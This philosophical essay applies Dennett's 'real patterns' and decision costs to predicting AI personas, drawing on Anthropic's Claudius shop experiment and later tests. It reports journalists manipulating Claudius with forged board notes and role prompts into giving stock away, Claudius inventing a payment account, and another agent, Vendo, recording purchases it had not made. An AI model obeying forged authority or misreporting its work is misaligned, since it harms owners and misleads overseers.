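An AI fund manager whose errors are predictable in direction but not in size may be predictable enough for one person and not for another. A rival investor who only wants to know which shares it will buy next can use the record of its trades. An insurer who has to cover its losses needs to know how large they will be, and the record helps much less with that. Both use the same record, so it would be odd to say that the pattern is real for the investor but not for the insurer.

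There are three separate questions here: whether a pattern exists in the data, which existing pattern someone should use, and whether they should act on a particular prediction. The predictor's purposes clearly affect which pattern to use and when to act, but philosophers disagree about whether those purposes also affect which patterns exist.

### Patterns that nobody has noticed

Dennett counts a pattern as real if it has a description shorter than the bit map, regardless of anyone's interests. He points out that creatures with other senses or interests might notice real patterns that we miss. Chess experts likewise see patterns that novices don't. An expert can accurately recall a position from a real game but does much worse when the same pieces are placed at random, while a novice finds both equally hard. The expert's training didn't create the order on the board. Similarly, an employee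 who had dealt with Claudius for months might have known at a glance that a request would succeed, while a newcomer reading the same messages would have had no idea.

An observer's interests affect which pattern it uses. Dennett borrows an example from the philosopher William Wimsatt. A bird that eats insects has to track them one at a time, whereas an anteater can treat ants as a mass that is denser in some places than in others. Both patterns are in the insects' movements, and each animal uses the one that suits its way of feeding. Gładziejewski similarly holds that how well a short program describes some data doesn't depend on the observer, but that the observer's goals determine how much detail the description can leave out, how accurate the predictions must be and how much computation is worthwhile.

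The predictor's purposes can still affect the answer through the choice of data. A customer might keep a record of Claudius's replies, and an accountant a record of its bank balance. The description "agrees politely with everyone" would help compress the customer's record but do little to compress the accountant's. The choice of code also matters when the record is short. But once the data and the code are fixed, whether a shorter description exists is a mathematical fact that doesn't depend on anyone's purposes.

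### Two interpreters of Ella

The choice between patterns becomes harder when they lead to different predictions about something important. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown, the two men who bet on the dots, interpreting a woman called Ella. Each describes her beliefs and desires, such as her belief that she should get her queen out early at chess, or her liking for talking about football on Mondays. The two men agree about her general outlook but not about every detail. Sometimes both predict her correctly, and sometimes both are wrong and attribute the failure to noise. At other times their predictions differ, and in the most serious case Brown predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't.

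Dennett thinks that if Ella does kill herself, it doesn't follow that Brown understood her better, even though that may seem obvious. Brown has been wrong too, perhaps about whether she would order steak or lobster, and he treated those mistakes as noise. Jones can treat this one the same way. It is a terrible thing to have missed, but in his record it is one failure among many. Anyone watching the last few seconds closely would have seen evidence for Brown's prediction, but only in details that the design or physical stance would pick up, and both men had chosen to ignore such details to predict more quickly.

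Suppose Brown and Jones each predict the answers to the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions. They agree on 860 and are right about 800 of those. They disagree on the other 140, and each is right about 70. They are then equally accurate, each right 87% of the time. If nothing distinguishes the cases Brown gets right from those Jones gets right, neither can improve his account by studying his mistakes.

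Davidson compared rival interpretations of a person to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperature with different numbers. Dennett considers this a poor analogy because people who use different scales never disagree about whether a pond will freeze, whereas Jones and Brown do disagree about what Ella will do. He concludes that both patterns can be equally real, that there need be no deeper fact about which one describes what she really believes, and that observers may choose between them on practical grounds.

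An interpretation can still be plainly wrong. In one of his examples, an interpreter explains away a failure by saying that Ella didn't believe the gun was loaded because she mistook the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates. The interpreter then needs another story to explain why she made that mistake.

Two employees could have disagreed about Claudius in a similar way, if one thought it wanted profit and the other thought it wanted to please its customers. The table lists four actions that Anthropic described after the first phase of the shop experiment and shows whether each employee would count them as pattern or noise.

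| What Claudius did | "It wants profit" | "It wants to please customers" |
|---|---|---|
| Found two sellers of Dutch goods on request | Pattern | Pattern |
| Raised the price of a popular citrus fruit from $2.50 to $2.95 | Pattern | Noise |
| Sold metal cubes for less than they cost | Noise | Pattern |
| Passed up $100 for a six-pack worth $15 | Noise | Noise |

The employees would disagree about whether the price rise or the cheap cubes were the lapse. But unlike Jones's and Brown's accounts, theirs are not equally good. Claudius raised a price because of high demand only once but gave discounts to many people, so the employee who thought it wanted to please would have been right more often. Two interpretations can be equally good, but we have to compare how often each is right before concluding that they are.

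### Who decides which patterns are real

Ladyman and Ross don't want the reality of a pattern to depend on how much noise an observer will tolerate. According to McAllister, they also wanted to keep the number of real patterns from growing too large, so they added the condition that no more economical pattern make the same predictions. They ask what a physically possible device could predict, so it doesn't matter what any actual person would bother to work out.

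They could say that Dennett gives up on Ella too early. Someone who consults both men knows that they are right 93% of the time when they agree, and that each is equally likely to be right when they disagree. Neither man alone has this information. By the code-length formula used for the frames, listing the exceptions takes about 557 bits for either account alone and about 454 for the two together. The combination is shorter if the second account adds fewer than 103 bits, which is possible because the men agree about most of Ella's outlook and the second account could be a short list of changes to the first. Dennett could accept this combined pattern as real too, and reply that Jones may still prefer his own because it is quicker to use.

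McAllister objects that Ladyman and Ross rely on current physics to say which devices are possible, although they are supposed to be explaining how we get from patterns in data to conclusions about what the world contains. He also reads their condition as allowing only one real pattern in any set of data, and objects that they give no reason to think only one has a cause. He therefore regards the preference for the most economical pattern as a practical choice after all. It is less clear whether the condition would exclude one of Ella's interpreters, since each predicts some of her acts that the other misses.

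McAllister, who holds that every pattern is real, also has an answer to the idea that real patterns are the ones that go on working. If a pattern fits one set of data with 10% noise and the next with 30%, he says, we have learned only that the second set contains more noise relative to that pattern, not that the pattern was never there. Noise can also turn out to be useful. Astronomers studying starlight disregarded the marks that ozone in the Earth's atmosphere left on their measurements, but in 2005 the astrophysicist Elizabeth Griffin used old measurements of this kind to find out how ozone levels had changed during the twentieth century.

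Dennett's discussion of astrology suggests a reply. Astrologers have an elaborate system of patterns, but nobody has got rich by betting on them, "only by selling the patterns to others". By contrast, attributing beliefs and desires to people helps us anticipate what they will do. McAllister could agree that this is an excellent reason to ignore astrology but deny that it shows what exists. He allows scientists to choose which patterns to study by any criteria they like.

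Millhouse thinks Dennett's test leaves unclear how strongly we should take a pattern to exist, because it measures how well a description predicts the data and not how naturally it fits the system that produced them. For example, two computer programs can give the same output by different methods, and a description of the output alone doesn't show which method is in use. He therefore judges a pattern by how complex an interpretation of the system it requires.

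Most of this dispute makes no difference to someone who wants to predict what a persona will do next. Everyone in it can accept that Claudius's softness towards customers supported good predictions, whether or not they would call it real. Millhouse's complaint does matter for prediction, because two methods that give the same results in familiar cases may give different results in new ones, and a predictor who knows only the results won't anticipate the difference.

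### What a mistake costs

If Ella's friends stay away when she is in danger, she may die, whereas a needless visit takes up only an evening. They should therefore act on Brown's warning, even though his account of her is no more accurate overall than Jones's.

We can put this reasoning into a formula. Suppose that acting on a correct prediction gains b, acting on a wrong one loses c, and doing nothing has no effect either way. If the predictions are right with probability a, the average result of acting is

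a × b − (1 − a) × c

which is positive when

a > c/(b + c)

A casual user may gain about as much from a correct prediction as they lose from a wrong one. They would then break even at 50% accuracy, so an account of a persona that is right 85% of the time is easily good enough. An auditor who uses the same account to approve the persona's payments without checking them may need it to be far more accurate. If the auditor saves $1 for every payment that is as predicted and loses $99 for every one that isn't, they break even at 99% accuracy. At 85%, they lose an average of $14 per payment.

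A more detailed account might be right 95% of the time but take 30 cents' worth of effort per prediction. The table also includes an office manager, who loses $9 per mistake, and shows each person's average gain or loss.

| Predictor | Loss from an error, per $1 gained | Accuracy needed, ignoring effort | Simple account (85%) | Detailed account (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual user | $1 | 50% | +$0.70 | +$0.60 |
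| Office manager | $9 | 90% | −$0.50 | +$0.20 |
| Auditor | $99 | 99% | −$14.00 | −$4.30 |

The casual user should choose the simple account, the manager the detailed one, and the auditor neither. The persona and the patterns in its behavior are the same in every row.

The persona may still be useful to the auditor. The figure of 85% is an average, and some predictions may be far more reliable than others. The auditor can also use the persona to choose which payments to check, which is less risky than using it to approve payments unseen. Suppose 50 of 1,000 payments are improper and the auditor has time to check only 100. Checking at random will find about five improper payments. If the auditor expects the persona to give way when customers plead, and half of the improper payments are among the 100 where customers pleaded most, checking those 100 will find 25. A wrong guess about a payment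 would waste only one check.

Someone who can adjust the odds can profit from a much weaker pattern. At 85% accuracy, it is worth risking up to $5.67 to win $1, and at 51%, up to $1.04. But the bettor has to know something that the odds don't reflect. If everyone knows that Seymour Cash approves 89% of requests, a winning bet on approval will pay little, and a bettor who knows nothing more will only break even. People who rely on a persona can't usually set odds, but they can often limit the losses from its mistakes, for example by capping how much it may spend.

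### Claudius's customers and its owners

Claudius's customers risked very little by guessing what it would do. If typing a request takes 50 cents' worth of time and a successful one saves $20, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above one in forty. In the first phase, success was evidently much more likely than that. Anthropic reported that Claudius handed out numerous discount codes and let many other customers use them to reduce prices it had already quoted. Customers could also learn not to order sensitive items or ask how to make harmful substances, because Claudius refused both kinds of request.

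The shop's owners needed to rely on Claudius not to do anything ruinous while nobody was watching, and they couldn't. It quoted prices for metal cubes without looking up what they cost, and the shop's steepest loss came from buying a large number of cubes to sell for less than it had paid. For a time it told customers to send their payments to an account it had made up. A customer who wanted a cheap cube could ignore that mistake, but for the owners it could outweigh many sensible replies. They also couldn't predict whether Claudius would again take itself for a man in a blazer. Anthropic didn't know what had triggered that episode or how Claudius had recovered, and concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business.

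In the second phase, newer models ran the shop with better tools, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic gave much of the credit to a rule that Claudius had to research a new product's price and delivery time before quoting them. This made Claudius more predictable. Other changes, such as a tool for collecting payment before ordering, made its errors less expensive. If an order brings in $20 of profit when the customer pays but leaves the shop with $80 of unwanted goods when the customer disappears, Claudius has to be right about customers more than 80% of the time for the shop to make money. If customers pay first and a bad order wastes only $5 of effort, it has to be right only a little more than 20% of the time.

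The owners could now expect Claudius to set sensible prices when customers dealt with it in good faith, but not to see through tricks. A member of staff convinced it, without any evidence, that a whole department had voted to name its chief executive "Big Dawg", then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", after a colleague. Claudius eventually announced that Mihir was in charge. When somebody reported shoplifting, it tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. Anthropic also noticed that staff had grown tired of pressing Claudius for discounts, which may explain part of the improvement in the accounts.

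PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that nearly 70 journalists in the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom dealt with Claudius and twice got it to cut every price to zero. The first time, they persuaded it to embrace its "communist roots". The second time, they showed it forged notes of a meeting at which the board had supposedly suspended its supervisor's authority. It finished more than $1,000 in debt. The reporter who ran the test wrote, in an account carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima, that it gave away nearly all its stock within days, including a PlayStation 5 that someone had talked it into buying for "marketing purposes".

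An average success rate can badly mislead an owner in this position. If each of 70 journalists tries three tricks, Claudius faces 210 attempts, and it would need a 99.7% chance of resisting each one to have even a 50% chance of resisting them all. For the journalists, one success was enough to make up for all the failures. The attempts also aren't a random sample of requests, because customers who discover a weakness will come back to it and tell their friends. A persona that behaves sensibly with 99% of ordinary customers may fail much more often once people start looking for requests that make it fail.

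Both sides had to revise their expectations as the agents changed. Lukas Petersson, whose company, Andon Labs, set up the machines with Anthropic, said that the office machine was running so well after six months that it was getting boring, and that after a year he doubted humans could do much better (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). He has an interest in saying so, but a test at *Fortune* gives him some support. About 25 journalists tried to trick Vendo, another of the company's agents, which had to buy supplies for a conference. Vendo refused to buy firearms and rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper.

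However, Vendo lost track of several orders when dozens of requests arrived at once. It recorded purchases it hadn't made, then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived barely in time. Someone trying to trick Vendo would have found that it consistently resisted, but an organiser who needed the supplies on the day would have been wise to check its notes against the actual orders.

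### Predictions in unfamiliar settings

The newsroom test also shows how a persona's record can mislead when its surroundings change. Inconsistency is only part of the reason. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how well anyone could predict an ideal agent that never lapses. They assume that the agent has a correct internal model of what its actions cause in the setting where we have watched it, and that the agent always chooses the action it expects to work best. We can then predict its choice in that setting by working out which action really is best, but in a new setting we may be unable to predict anything.

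Their example is an AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Patients come in five equally common types. Two of the types have a certain level of blood pressure, and we know that B cures both while A cures only one. The AI now has to treat people who are also taking a second drug, which puts everyone at that level of blood pressure. Nobody has seen how the other three types respond to either treatment at that level.

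| If, among the other three types | Patients B would cure | Patients A would cure | B's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| B cures all and A cures none | 100% | 20% | +80 points |
| A cures all and B cures none | 40% | 80% | −40 points |

The AI's internal model includes some assumption about these patients, but we can't infer it from the AI's past choices, so we can't rule out either treatment. Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable if we can rule out at least one of its possible actions, and strongly predictable if we can rule out all but one. This AI is neither, even though it is perfectly rational and we know exactly what it wants.

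The prediction would be safe if the new setting were more like the old one. Suppose that 90% of patients already had that level of blood pressure, and that B cured all of them while A cured half. Those patients would put B 45 percentage points ahead, and the remaining 10% could change this by at most 10 points, so we could be sure that the AI would choose B. At the other extreme, suppose the AI learns that something about the patients has changed, but we don't know what. Bellot and colleagues proved that we then can't rule out any action, however long we have watched the AI.

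The range widens further if the AI's beliefs about probabilities may be slightly inaccurate, with B's possible advantage running from −55 to +88 points. It also widens if the AI is pursuing a goal that only resembles the one we have in mind. If we know nothing about how the two goals are related, we can't use the AI's past behaviour to predict its choices in the new setting. The range narrows if we watch the AI in several different settings or know something about what causes what.

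These are limits on what we can prove, so they allow for every internal model that fits the AI's behavior, including very strange ones. In practice we can often assume that a persona knows what most people know. A model trained on medical writing probably has ordinary views about drugs and blood pressure, and someone who assumes so will usually predict it better than the limits suggest. But that assumption comes from the design stance, or from Dennett's rule that an agent will believe what it ought to, rather than from the persona's own record.

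A persona can also behave differently when its circumstances change, as the fund managers did when they took over another model's drifting record. Ukrainian journalist Dmytro Syzov's article *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (2026) describes a simulated market in which Claude Opus 5 ran a vending machine beside those of rival models. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15 for a drink, then charged $2.14 itself, and Opus's sales of water fell to nothing overnight. Opus accused Sol of manipulation, matched the price, and went on to become the most effective capitalist of the group. Someone who knew only Claudius might have expected any Claude model to be easy to take advantage of in business. Both the model and the setting had changed since Claudius's time, so we can't tell which made the difference.

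Some questions about a persona remain open no matter how many settings we observe it in. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a lending agent means to treat applicants fairly, meaning that it believes each of them would have done equally well as a member of another group. Bellot and colleagues showed that no pattern of decisions can establish this, because it concerns what the agent thinks would have happened in circumstances that never arose. A bank that only wants to predict how many loans the agent will approve next month doesn't need to answer this question.
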